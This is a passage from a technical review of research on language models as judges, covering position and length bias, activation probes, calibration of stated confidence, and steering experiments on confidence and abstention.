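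With the answers in one order, the judges agreed with the human labels 48.3% of the time. Averaging over both orders lowered this to 45.6%. A judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time, so removing this bias revealed the judges' preference for the longer, worse answer. On the easier part of LLMBar, the same judges had a median accuracy of 89%.

The researchers then trained two kinds of probe on the same judges. One uses the *logit lens*, which turns the activations at an earlier layer into token scores by applying the model's own final step. This gives a provisional verdict for every layer. The lens probe is a logistic regression on these verdicts, so for a model with 40 layers it has only 41 parameters. The other probe, called the activation probe here, uses 48 numbers that summarise the activations themselves.

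| Method on adversarial LLMBar | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Verdict, one order | 48.3% |
| Verdict, both orders averaged | 45.6% |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 79.9% |
| Lens probe | 75.8% |
| Activation probe | 84.6% |
| Lens probe, surface features removed | 61.0% |
| Activation probe, surface features removed | 68.6% |
| Activation probe, surface features removed, labels shuffled | 50.7% |

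The activation probe is 39 points more accurate than the averaged verdict. But it is less than 5 points better than a rule that only compares the answers' lengths, and the lens probe is worse than that rule. Most of the 39 points could therefore come from learning that shorter answers win on this benchmark.

To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram used regression to predict each probe's input from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and then subtracted the prediction. In simplified form, they replaced the input x with x − Bs, where s lists the nine features and B contains the regression weights. The activation probe still reached 68.6%. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, a probe reached 68.4% and the averaged verdict reached 48.2%. So the activations predict human preferences beyond what the length rule can explain.

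It is uncertain how much the internal signal captures beyond surface features. Subtracting Bs removes only linear relationships, and the nine features do not cover the answers' vocabulary, which alone outperformed the probes of clinical claims. But the subtraction also removes any signal of real merit that correlates with length or formatting.

The verdict is also an unusually weak baseline here. Reversing every averaged verdict would raise accuracy from 45.6% to 54.4%, which anyone with a few labels could discover. In a separate analysis of the layers, a reader restricted to the final layer reached 58.2%, compared with 73.8% for all layers. Some of the gain therefore comes from having labels and some from the earlier layers.

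### Eight benchmarks and the length rule

Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the comparison on seven other pairwise benchmarks, including preferences of ordinary users (Chatbot Arena), pairs with one correct and one subtly wrong answer (JudgeBench) and choices about safety (PKU-SafeRLHF). The second column shows their *surface-confound score*, which is the accuracy of a classifier that receives only the lengths of the answers.

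| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | 63.1% |
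| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | 55.5% |
| Mean | 66% | 57.7% | 62.5% | 69.4% | 72.1% |

The lens probe beats the one-order verdict on every benchmark, by 11.7 points on average. Averaging the verdicts from both orders, which needs no labels, closes 4.8 points of that gap.

The surface-confound score predicts how much the probe improves on the one-order verdict, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight benchmarks. Scores from one run also predicted the gains in a second run, with a correlation of 0.95. Mukherjee and Sitaram take this as a sign that internal signals are worth reading when surface features distort the judge's output.

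However, part of the correlation arises because the probe learns from the benchmark's labels and can decode length, so it gains more wherever length predicts the label. The published correlation uses probes without surface controls. On RewardBench 2, the probe gained 22 points, but only about 9 points above shuffled labels remained after the controls. The score also doesn't show whether the judge's length bias does harm. It would be just as high on a benchmark where the longer answer is usually better and a preference for length would help.

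The probes did not transfer well to other benchmarks. One trained on LLMBar lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 29 points, which could happen if it had learned to prefer short answers and longer answers tend to be better on RewardBench 2. Probes transferred better between judges. One trained on 49 judges improved the fiftieth judge's agreement with human labels by 7.7 points on LLMBar but made results slightly worse on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2.

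### Changing activations in 41 judges

To find where a verdict forms, Mukherjee and Sitaram ran each judge on the same pair in both orders and copied the activations at the point of decision from one run into the other. In the median judge, the copied activations first changed the verdict 58% of the way through the layers, while the logit lens could not recover the final verdict until 91%. Copying changed the verdict at an earlier layer than the logit lens could recover it in 34 of 39 judges. These depths are approximate because the test tried ten depths on 8 to 12 pairs per judge. When a judge scored a single answer against a rubric, the decision formed later, in the last tenth of the layers.

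Some of the position bias passes through a few *attention heads*, components that move information from one part of the text to another. Switching off the most important ones reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced it by 51% on others.

Length bias corresponds to a direction in the activations. Removing that direction changed the measured bias from 0.41 to −0.11, but agreement with human labels stayed the same. This counts against a simple account in which length bias overrides a correct preference the judge has already formed, because removing the bias should then have improved the verdicts. These interventions show that changing the activations can change a verdict, but not that the judge normally relies on those activations to reach it. The depth at which an intervention could first change a judge's verdict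 was also unrelated to how much a probe improved on that verdict (correlation 0.06).

A common shortcut estimates each component's importance from its direct contribution to the output, without switching anything off. The resulting ranking correlated only 0.31 with the ranking from interventions, because 82% of the biased effect passed through later components.

### Repeated sampling, prompts and fine-tuning

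Mukherjee and Sitaram compared the lens probe, using 256 labels, with simpler remedies for six judges on four benchmarks. The ordinary verdict was right 56.8% of the time. Accuracy was 58.1% with the majority of five sampled verdicts, 60.0% with averaging over both answer orders, 61.7% with an instruction to ignore length and position, and 68.2% with the probe. The probe's whole advantage came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, it was 1 to 5 points worse than the other methods.

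Only the probe benefited from the labels, because sampling and prompting cannot use them. A classifier based on length would have been a stronger baseline, since it beats the lens probe on both benchmarks that produced the probe's advantage.

Fine-tuning does use the labels, and its results were mixed:

| Judges | Labels | Verdict before training | Lens probe | Verdict after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
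| Four judges, small set of added weights trained (LoRA) | 256 | 55.0% | 63.4% | 72.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B, all parameters trained | 3,349 | 70.0% | 75.3% | 65.9% |

The LoRA judges did clearly better than the probe and reached 88.1% on LLMBar, so a small amount of training can make a model's stated verdicts match the labels more often than the probe does. After full fine-tuning, accuracy on safety questions fell from 71.6% to 56.9%. Mukherjee and Sitaram used standard settings without tuning them and warn that a better training setup might avoid the drop. The probe takes up 164 bytes of storage, compared with 94 gigabytes for the retrained model.

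They also used the probe to label preference data for training another model. On LLMBar, a small model trained on the judge's verdicts matched the human labels for 46.3% of the test pairs, one trained on the probe's labels for 78.7%, and one trained on human labels for 82.5%. The test had only 80 pairs and came from the same benchmark as the training data, where a learned preference for short answers would also have helped. On RewardBench 2, the gains were 3 points or less.

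### A preference probe without labels

Maiya and colleagues found a way to build a probe with no labels at all. They gave a model two answers and ended the prompt with a ready-made verdict, once in favour of choice 1 and once in favour of choice 2. They saved the activations φ₁ and φ₂ at the final token of the two versions and computed

d = (φ₁ − μ₁) − (φ₂ − μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages over the dataset. The subtraction cancels what the two versions share, such as the topic, and the averages remove the constant difference between the tokens "1" and "2". The unsupervised probe is the direction along which the vectors d vary most. Maiya and colleagues expected this to be the difference between a verdict that fits the model's own judgement and one that doesn't. With labels, they instead fitted a logistic regression, σ(w·d).

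They tested models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters on three datasets of rated texts and three of common-sense reasoning. The unsupervised probe agreed with the labels more often than prompting did for every model except the smallest, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. The prompted verdicts were averaged over both orders of the answers, so position bias does not explain the difference. Probes of small models usually beat prompted verdicts from much larger models of the same family. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that small models' activations hold rich information about quality even when their written output is weak.

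This is stronger evidence for information in the activations than a supervised probe can give, because the probe did not learn the preference from labels. The direction of greatest variation has no built-in sign, so it still takes a few labels to decide which end means "better". However, the study did not control for length, which could be what varies most between two summaries. Length is a less likely explanation for the results on the common-sense tasks.

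Adding labels improved the probes further, and for the Gemma 2 models the probes beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that LoRA beat probes, so neither method is reliably better. On LLMBar, the probes and the prompted verdicts of Llama 3.1 70B all did worse on the adversarial pairs, but the probes still did much better than the verdicts.

### Scores for single answers

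Girrbach and colleagues made ratings finer in the same way as stated confidence, by averaging the possible values weighted by their token probabilities:

S = Σ_k k × P(k)

P(k) is the token probability of rating k. This score was compared with two others: the probability that the judge says "yes" when asked whether the answer is good, and the output of a probe on the activations at the position where the rating would appear.

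The two probability-based scores were as good as written ten-point ratings, or up to 5 percentage points better, at giving the preferred answer the higher score. The weighted score and the written ten-point rating correlated best with ratings by people or GPT-4, at about 0.6 for strong models, so the extra detail in the probability-based scores mainly helped to separate close answers. The probes were most useful when the token probabilities were poor. Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, did not follow the prompts for the probability-based scores, but a probe still recovered useful ratings from it.

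Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, combine information from several layers before they compute the score. Their method, LAGER, leaves the judge unchanged. In simplified form:

S = Σ_k k × softmax_k(Σ_ℓ a_ℓ z_ℓ(k))

Here z_ℓ(k) is the score that layer ℓ gives to the token for rating k, a_ℓ is the weight of that layer, and softmax turns the combined scores into probabilities. Lai and colleagues started from the observation that middle and upper layers often match human judgements better than the last layer does. LAGER improved on the best rival method by up to 7.5% and matched or beat methods in which the judge writes out its reasoning before rating.

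Mukherjee and Sitaram found no such gain. They had judges score answers in Indian languages against rubrics from two existing benchmarks, Samiksha and Pariksha. The table shows correlations with human scores.

| Benchmark | Judges | Written score | Best other layer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha | 50 | −0.006 | −0.005 | +0.017 |
| Pariksha | 44 | +0.013 | +0.003 | −0.053 |

They had predicted this result, reasoning that a judge shown only one answer can't be misled by differences in position or length. They reconcile it with LAGER by arguing that internal signals help when the error arises at the output stage. Such errors can come from misleading surface features or from badly calibrated probabilities for the rating tokens, and LAGER may be correcting the latter.

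The null result is too weak to support much of this. The judges' written scores did not correlate with the human scores either, so the judges failed at the task, and there may have been nothing for a probe to recover. Each benchmark supplied only 80 human scores, which is few for fitting a probe and leaves an uncertainty of about 0.11 in each judge's correlation. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found that judges reached 58% to 66% of human agreement on subjective rubrics from two Indic benchmarks, so judges need not fail completely on this sort of material.

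Mukherjee and Sitaram's results also include a gain for single answers. Nine of their 64 models are *reward models*, which give an answer a numerical score instead of generating text. In these, a middle layer's correlation with the human label was 0.2 to 0.3 higher than the final score's. The more cautious reading is that LAGER refined scores that already partly followed human judgement, while in the rubric test there were no such scores to refine. Testing LAGER and a probe on the same judges and answers would give stronger evidence than comparing the two papers.

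### Why the format changes the score

The same judge can rate an answer differently depending on whether it has to give a number, a label or a choice. In *Judge circuits explain format-induced inconsistency in LLM-as-a-judge*, which Mukherjee and Sitaram describe, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) traced the connections between components in judges from three model families. They found that different judging tasks share a small network in the middle and later layers, which feeds separate, fragile branches for each output format. On this account, a judge can evaluate an answer the same way each time and still give inconsistent scores, because the inconsistency arises when it converts the evaluation into a particular format.

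This would fit the poor agreement between confidence stated in numbers and in words. However, Feldhus and colleagues used attribution, which estimates the effect of connections instead of testing each one directly. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a simpler form of attribution unreliable, so the account needs to be tested by intervening directly on the format branches.

### Confidence in the verdict

A user who can't check every verdict needs to know which ones to doubt. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three possible signals: the confidence a model stated from 0 to 100, the share of ten sampled verdicts that agreed, and the token probability of the chosen answer. The study tested 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on the 350 pairs of JudgeBench.

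| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, ten samples | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.160 | 0.185 | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 | 0.345 | not given |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 0.474 | 0.543 | 0.535 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 0.742 | 0.689 | 0.646 |

Repeated sampling did not help most of these judges. GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same verdict every time, so its ten samples implied about 98% confidence, but its accuracy was 63%.

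The lowest rows probably overstate the models' overconfidence. Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, yet Mistral Nemo was right on only 20% of pairs, and the paper does not explain why. Wrongly formatted replies or a stricter scoring rule could be the cause. With 50% accuracy and the same stated confidence, its ECE would be about 0.45 instead of 0.74. The better judges are overconfident regardless of what caused Mistral Nemo's low accuracy.

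Combining judges improved both accuracy and calibration. A majority vote was right 80.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.108. When Qwen3-235B read the other models' verdicts and explanations before deciding, it was right 86.3% of the time, with an ECE of 0.064, but GPT-4o in the same role was right only 49.7% of the time. JudgeBench answers are objectively right or wrong. For subjective rubrics, Mukherjee and colleagues found that groups of judges converge on what the judges have in common, which differs from what people value, so agreement among judges is a poor reason for confidence on those rubrics.

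Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes to predict whether a judge's verdict was right. Their judges reason in writing before giving a verdict, and the prompt asks them to express any doubt as they reason. The probe is a linear function of a middle layer's activations at the last token. The researchers fitted it to 4,000 labelled verdicts by minimising the Brier score and limited its output to between 0 and 1. Half of the labels came from questions that have a correct answer and half from human preferences. The table gives the ECE for two of their eight judges.

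| Test set | Judge | Stated | Majority of ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness questions like those in training | Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| | Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench | Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| | Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | Llama 70B | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| | Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probe is much better calibrated on the first two sets and worse on RewardBench. RewardBench is easy, with the two judges right on 89% and 94% of it, so their high stated confidence happens to be accurate there, while the probe is too cautious. Radharapu and colleagues consider this caution useful where mistakes have serious consequences.

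The probe improves on stated confidence almost entirely in calibration. On JudgeBench, its AUROC averaged over seven judges was 0.616, against 0.604 for stated confidence. For Llama 70B, the two values were 0.581 and 0.580. A user who wants to send the most doubtful verdicts to a human checker would therefore gain almost nothing by using the probe instead of stated confidence. As in the forecasting study, the comparison does not include recalibrated stated confidence, though recalibration may not transfer to new questions.

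Running the probe takes about a tenth as much compute as sampling ten verdicts, since it needs only one. That estimate leaves out the 4,000 labels, and developers may have to train the probe again if they retrain the judge.

On misleading pairs, internal signals rank verdicts by reliability better than the judge's margin between the two answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram discarded the least confident verdicts step by step and averaged the accuracy of the rest. On LLMBar this average was 0.822 with the probe's confidence and 0.431 with the judge's margin, so the margin tended to be largest when the verdict was wrong. On JudgeBench the judge's margin did slightly better, at 0.567 against the probe's 0.555.

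### When averaging both orders is enough

On the four benchmarks where length predicts the label less than 60% of the time, mean accuracy is 58.8% for averaging both orders, 58.7% for the lens probe and 59.5% for the activation probe. The four benchmarks include Chatbot Arena, which is closest to everyday use. A probe is hard to justify for a difference this small, because it needs labels and access to activations, while averaging needs only a second run of the judge.

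Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest training a probe when the length-only classifier is at least 75% accurate. They took this threshold from the same eight benchmarks and advise checking it elsewhere. Among the benchmarks above the threshold, the probe beat averaging by 30 points on LLMBar and 16 on RewardBench 2, but by only 5 on the easy part of RewardBench, where averaging had already fixed most of the errors. Anyone who follows the rule should also compare the probe with the length-only classifier on new pairs where length doesn't predict the better answer.

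When a model grades a single answer, there is no answer order to average over. The equivalent simple step is to average the possible grades, weighted by their token probabilities, which reduces ties and needs no labels. If those probabilities are unusable, a probe is worth trying, provided there are enough human scores to test whether it does better.

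## How a stated confidence is produced: experiments that alter activations

Changing a model's activations while it runs can test whether the information in them affects the confidence the model states, which a probe cannot do. Three studies from March 2026 combine such experiments with probes. They appear to disagree about whether a model has one internal confidence signal that its outputs reflect poorly, or separate signals for how likely it is to be right and how sure it sounds.

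### What each intervention can show

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, could predict stated confidence with probes at many positions in the prompt, including some where changing the activations had no effect on it. They used five kinds of intervention:

- Steering at one position tests whether stated confidence moves up or down.
- Patching damages the input and then restores the original activations at one position, to see whether they are enough to bring the confidence back.
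- Noising replaces the activations at one position with an average over many questions, to see whether the model needs what was there.
- Swapping copies in the activations from a different question.
- Attention blocking stops attention heads from carrying information between two positions.

None of these experiments proves on its own that the model relied on the activations in the original run. The evidence is stronger when several methods identify the same position and altering the activations at neighbouring positions has no effect.

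### From the answer to the stated confidence

The main experiments use Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and trivia questions it answered in an earlier run. The prompt contains a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request to choose one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ends with "Confidence:", and the model writes its label after the colon.

The model might assess the answer only when it reaches that colon, or it might assess the answer by the line break and retrieve the result later. A model can only draw on earlier text, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on a request that comes afterwards. If changing those activations changes the label, the model must have made some assessment of the answer before the request.

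To make a steering vector, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues subtracted the average activations for 25 answers rated "No chance" from those for 25 rated "Almost certain". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector reflects stated confidence rather than correctness. Adding it at the line break raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, but in later layers (30 to 35). It had no effect at the token just after the line break or at the last token before the answer.

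Patching gave a similar result. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which made the model choose the lowest label, and then restored the original activations at one position. They measured the recovery as

recovery = (patched − damaged) / (original − damaged)

If stated confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.05 and patching brings it back to 0.27, the recovery is 24%. Restoring the line break's activations at layer 25 recovered 24.3%, while restoring the next token's recovered nothing. Noising the line break also partly disrupted the ratings.

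Replacing the activations at the line break with those from a low-confidence answer to another question lowered the rating, and using those from a high-confidence answer raised it. Both effects were larger than those of swaps between answers of similar confidence. This suggests that the line break stores an assessment of the answer and not just its content, because swapping content alone should disrupt the rating equally, whatever the confidence of the other answer. The swap could still transfer something that correlates with confidence, such as how familiar the subject is.

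Attention blocking shows how the information travels. The results below come from a shorter prompt that asks for a number from 0 to 9.

| Proposed step | Connection blocked | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The line break gathers information from the answer | Line break to answer | About 20%, at layers 22–28 |
| The final colon retrieves it from the line break | Colon to line break | About 21%, at layers 30–36 |
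| The colon does not assess the answer itself | Colon to question and answer | About 10%, the same as a control |

Confidence information also travels by routes other than the line break. With the long prompt, blocking the colon's connection to the line break had no effect, probably because the information can also pass through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. When no later token could read the answer, 70% of the labels changed. When only the line break could read it, 40% changed, so other tokens must read the answer too. Some of these tokens come after the request for a rating, so part of the assessment may happen after the request, even if not at the final colon. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues describe the stored confidence as the dominant pathway, but not the only one.

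They also conclude that the model forms this confidence automatically while it generates an answer. The experiments support a slightly narrower claim, because the model was reading an answer rather than generating one. An opening line described the answer as one the model had given before, and that line may itself prompt some evaluation. The text before the answer differed from the text in the original run, so the activations would differ too.

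The effects at the line break also appeared with a 0-to-100 scale, on mathematics and MMLU questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping worked, but noising the line break had no effect. Probes found the same information near the end of the written reasoning, so the model could also retrieve it from there.

### What token probabilities leave unexplained

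Stated confidence could simply reflect how probable the answer's tokens were when the model wrote them. To check, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues predicted stated confidence from six summaries of those probabilities, such as their average and minimum, and then added the activations at the line break. R² is the share of the variation in stated confidence that a prediction accounts for:

R²(unique to activations) = R²(both) − R²(token probabilities)

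The token probabilities explained 10% of the variation and the activations explained a further 38%. Another probe at the line break, with a tuned limit on its weights, explained about 75% by itself, so 38% may be an underestimate.

The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model evaluates more richly how well the answer fits the question. But the probe predicts the confidence the model will state, not whether the answer is right. Stated confidence was worse than average token probability at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75), so whatever else goes into it did not improve the ranking.

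Some of the addition may be inflation. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inflated confidence in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to a small set of components in the middle and late layers. At least 80% of these components were the same across datasets, which suggests the inflation depends little on the question's subject.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

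Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, investigated why stated confidence differs from accuracy. They tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three prompts. The first asked the model to solve a problem, the second asked it to rate its chance of success without attempting the problem, and the third asked for both a solution and a rating.

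They measured accuracy on each question as the share of 50 attempts that were correct. They trained one probe to predict this accuracy from activations under the solving prompt, and another to predict stated confidence from activations under the rating prompt. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probes reached an R² of 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence on new questions. The cosine between the two probes' weight vectors stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the vectors were almost perpendicular.

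As with the directions for evidence grade and truth, the angle alone is weak evidence, so Miao and Ungar also removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and retested the probe for stated confidence. That probe kept 96% to 99% of its R². When they instead removed the ten best directions for stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. Each probe's R² fell to about zero when its own ten directions were removed. Most of the decodable information about accuracy is therefore separate from the information about stated confidence, though the two overlap modestly in some layers.

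The angle between the confidence and accuracy directions changed with the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar defined the confidence direction as the average activations for high stated confidence minus those for low, and defined the accuracy direction in the same way. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21 (about 75°). Under the joint prompt, the cosine was negative in all layers and reached −0.63 at layer 15 (about 129°). Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model treats signs of effort on a hard problem as engagement, which raises its confidence.

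The prompts don't fit this explanation well. The joint prompt has the model state its confidence before solving the problem, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning that could contaminate them. The instruction changed, so the result shows that the relation between the two directions depends on what the model is asked to do. A negative cosine also doesn't prove that stated confidence falls as accuracy rises, because other components of the activations affect stated confidence too.

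### Steering stated confidence towards a probe's estimate

Miao and Ungar also built a steering vector for stated confidence. They varied the rating prompt by adding one of 11 notes, some telling the model to be very cautious and others to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average activations of low-confidence replies from those of high-confidence replies, then averaged the differences across questions. On mathematics problems, steering changed Llama's mean stated confidence from 45% to 18% in one direction and to 86% in the other. Vectors built from mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on other subjects, though only weakly in Qwen. Vectors from base models worked in their instruction-tuned versions.

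Comparing replies to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but the remaining difference is largely between the notes. The vector may therefore represent an instruction to sound sure or unsure. Its length was also up to 75% of the average activation length in these tests, compared with 6% or 15% for the vectors that Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues added.

To improve calibration, Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each question, then recalibrated that estimate. They chose the steering strength at which the model's stated confidence matches the recalibrated estimate on average, and applied it while the model rated its confidence without solving the question. The final confidence is the mean of 50 such ratings.

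| Model, on mathematics problems | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The improvement is large, but the information in the steered number comes from the probe. A developer could show users the probe's estimate directly, without steering or 50 ratings. The comparison also omits stated confidence recalibrated with the same labels. Miao and Ungar conclude that miscalibration is a failure to read out knowledge the model has. Their experiment shows that steering can move the stated number to match an outside estimate, which would be possible even if the probe had only learned which kinds of problem are hard.

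### Confidence and the decision not to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence also affects when a model declines to answer. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled to improve calibration. In a separate run, each model saw its answer and chose one of the ten confidence labels. The researchers then asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

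OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Token-based confidence from the first run predicted whether it would abstain much better than the question's difficulty or subject did. In a statistical model of these choices, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. It got 69.1% of the questions it answered right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything, which is a small gain given that it declined more than half.

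The researchers also told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it did not follow the rule closely. When its token-based confidence was 80%, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%.

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence, 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence, and about 28% without steering. The researchers built the steering vector from questions with a large or small gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so it may push the model directly towards or away from abstaining, rather than by changing its confidence.

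The same problem affects their estimate that shifts in confidence explain 67% of the steering effect. They measure those shifts partly by the probability of the abstention option, and the model abstains whenever that option has the highest probability, so the supposed cause is nearly the same as the outcome.

This problem does not affect what stated confidence adds to token-based confidence. In all four models, each measure helped predict whether the model would abstain, even when the analysis included the other. The two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence was worse than token-based confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones.

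Kumaran, Daw and colleagues then used probes to predict stated and token-based confidence from Gemma's activations at the last token before its answer. The activations explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence, 27 percentage points more than token-based confidence did. They explained 58% of the variation in token-based confidence, 45 points more than stated confidence did. Adding either measure to the activations did not improve predictions of the other. The researchers conclude that both measures are lossy outputs of a richer internal representation. For token-based confidence this is partly true by design, because the model computes its answer probabilities from the activations at that token.

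Although the activations held a richer representation, they did not predict correctness better than token-based confidence did (AUROC 0.59 against 0.62). These values need some caution, because the paper also reports an AUROC of 0.81 for Gemma's token-based confidence on a separate set of questions from the same collection. Rescaling can't explain the difference, because AUROC depends only on ranking, which rescaling doesn't change.

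### One internal confidence or two signals

The accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the studies compare different quantities at different moments.

| | Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues | Miao and Ungar | Kumaran, Daw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model for activations | Gemma 3 27B | Base models, 7–8B | Gemma 3 27B |
| Main task | Trivia, free answers | Mathematics problems | Facts, four options |
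| Activations taken | Just after the answer | Before any answer | Just before the answer |
| Quantities compared | Stated confidence and token probabilities | Stated confidence and accuracy over 50 attempts | Stated and token-based confidence |

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues describe one rich representation, meaning that probes can predict both stated and token-based confidence from the same activation vector. Miao and Ungar claim that probes for accuracy and stated confidence use different directions. Both claims can be true, because a single vector can hold several quantities in different directions. The probes for stated and token-based confidence also recovered largely different information, which fits a collection of partly separate signals better than one internal number that each output reflects with some noise.

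Another apparent conflict is that steering at the last token before the answer had no effect on stated confidence in the trivia experiments but a strong effect on abstention in the multiple-choice ones. At that point in the trivia experiments, the model has not yet produced an answer to assess, whereas in the multiple-choice experiments it has read all the options and the next token is its decision.

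Findings differ on how much the activations reveal about accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with accuracy when Miao and Ungar grouped questions into bins, whereas the correctness probe on Gemma was barely better than chance. Much of this difference may come from what each probe had to predict. The Qwen probe predicted accuracy on mathematics problems, which differ widely in difficulty, often in ways visible in the problem itself, and averaging over 50 attempts reduces the effect of luck. The Gemma probe had to predict whether a single answer to an obscure factual question was right. Correctness probes in other studies also did much worse when they could not rely on differences in difficulty between questions.

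Researchers could settle the matter by steering one model along its accuracy direction and measuring whether its stated confidence changes on the same questions. If it doesn't, the signals are separate in their effects as well as in what probes can decode. The evidence so far favours several partly independent signals, and gives little support to the idea that every model holds an accurate confidence which its stated number distorts.

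### Lowering confidence only where it is wrong

If signs of an error are present before the model states its confidence, an intervention might lower unjustified confidence without lowering justified confidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, using a method called *probe-conditioned head intervention*. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, then writes "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it is confident. Qwen3-4B wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time.

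The researchers trained a probe to distinguish wrong answers with a "yes" from correct answers with a "yes". It reads the activations at the fixed text between the answer and the confidence field. If the probe's probability of an error is at least 0.5, the method rescales the outputs of attention heads in the next four layers:

new output = [1 + (g − 1) × s] × old output

Here s is the probe's probability, or 0 if that probability is below 0.5, and g is a learned coefficient for each head. With g = 0.2 and s = 0.9, the head keeps 28% of its output. When s is 0, the head's output is unchanged. Training adjusts the coefficients so that "yes" becomes "no" after wrong answers and stays "yes" after correct ones.

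| Model and position of the intervention | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers changed to "no" | Correct answers changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 0.219 | 0.665 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, last token before "yes" or "no" | 0.117 | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, five earlier tokens | 0.092 | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma3-4B, none | 0.263 | 0.768 | – | – |
| Gemma3-4B, last token before "yes" or "no" | 0.169 | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
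| Gemma3-4B, five earlier tokens | 0.236 | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

The percentages in the last two columns cover only answers that were originally "yes". Suppose 250 of 1,000 such answers are wrong. Intervening at the last token in Qwen would correctly change 206 of them to "no", but would also change 81 of the 750 correct answers. Intervening at the five earlier tokens would change 158 wrong answers and 38 correct ones. Both interventions can therefore correct answers selectively, but the number of correct answers they spoil depends on how many were correct to begin with.

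Simple steering changed almost none of the replies. Li and colleagues built the steering vector from the difference between wrong answers with "yes" and wrong answers with "no", and Qwen gave so few wrong answers with "no" that the vector may have been poorly estimated.

The selectivity comes mainly from the probe, which learned from labelled answers to 5,000 problems. The natural baseline would be a program that replaces "yes" with "no" whenever the probe detects a likely error, without altering the attention heads. The experiment shows that components in later layers can turn the probe's warning into a different stated confidence, but not that the model would use the same information without the probe. Li and colleagues tested only a yes-or-no field, so the method may not carry over to percentages or evidence grades. For example, steering a direction for clinical evidence grades had no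 reliable effect on stated certainty.

### Which results extend to larger models

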